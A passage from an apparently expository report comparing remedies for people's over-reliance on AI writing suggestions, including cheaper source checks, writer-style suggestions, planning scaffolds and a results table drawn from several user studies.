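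It may be better to make checking easier. Welzel and Vincent describe research in which explanations of AI advice reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. Their own similarity display shows how much a writer has borrowed, but not whether the borrowed text is correct. Making checking easier lowers c in the checking rule. In the example of the work email, a 20-second check was worthwhile if at least one suggestion in 72 contained an error. If clicking on a date opened the source document at the right line and the check took three seconds, it would be worthwhile even if only one suggestion in 480 contained an error. Writers would then have good reason to keep checking even after moving to a much better model.

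### The remedies compared

The best remedy depends on the text. In the housing officer's letters, correct dates matter more than her voice, so a quick link to the tenancy agreement would help her more than personalised suggestions. For a letter of condolence, it makes more sense for the writer to start alone and ask the AI only for comments. Training people to understand the tool isn't a safe substitute for either approach, since participants in *From Use to Oversight* made more errors after the longer training video.

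In the table, an empty cell means that none of the studies described here provides a test.

| Remedy | Checking | Ownership | Time or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in the writer's style (*Who Owns the Text?*) | | Up 0.43 points out of 7 | No significant change in either |
| AI presented as a coach (*Who Owns the Text?*) | | Still 0.85 points below an unaided email | Quality about level with the email |
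| Sentences instead of paragraphs (Dhillon and colleagues) | | Fell by 3.65 points out of 20 instead of 5.65 | Lower grades and no time saved |
| Button or slider for short prompts (*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*) | | Median of 41 or 48 out of 100, up from 28 | More effort and frustration |
| Planning panels (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*) | | | First brief slightly better but 11.5 minutes slower |
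| Three prompts with short replies (Christenson and colleagues) | | 5 of 8 would submit the essay as their own, against 2 of 8 | Grades level |
| AI refines or comments on the person's own work (Yin; Chen and Chan) | | About level with writing by hand | Better advertisements from non-experts |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice (Buçinca and colleagues; not writing) | Followed 48% of wrong advice instead of 64% | | Overall accuracy level |
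| Questions about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Less over-reliance | | No more demanding |
| Written reasons for each decision (Tao and colleagues) | Accepted 41% of flawed suggestions instead of 65% | | Sound suggestions accepted about as often |
| Longer training video (*From Use to Oversight*) | More errors in the finished letters | No clear difference | |
| Planted errors as a routine check | | | |
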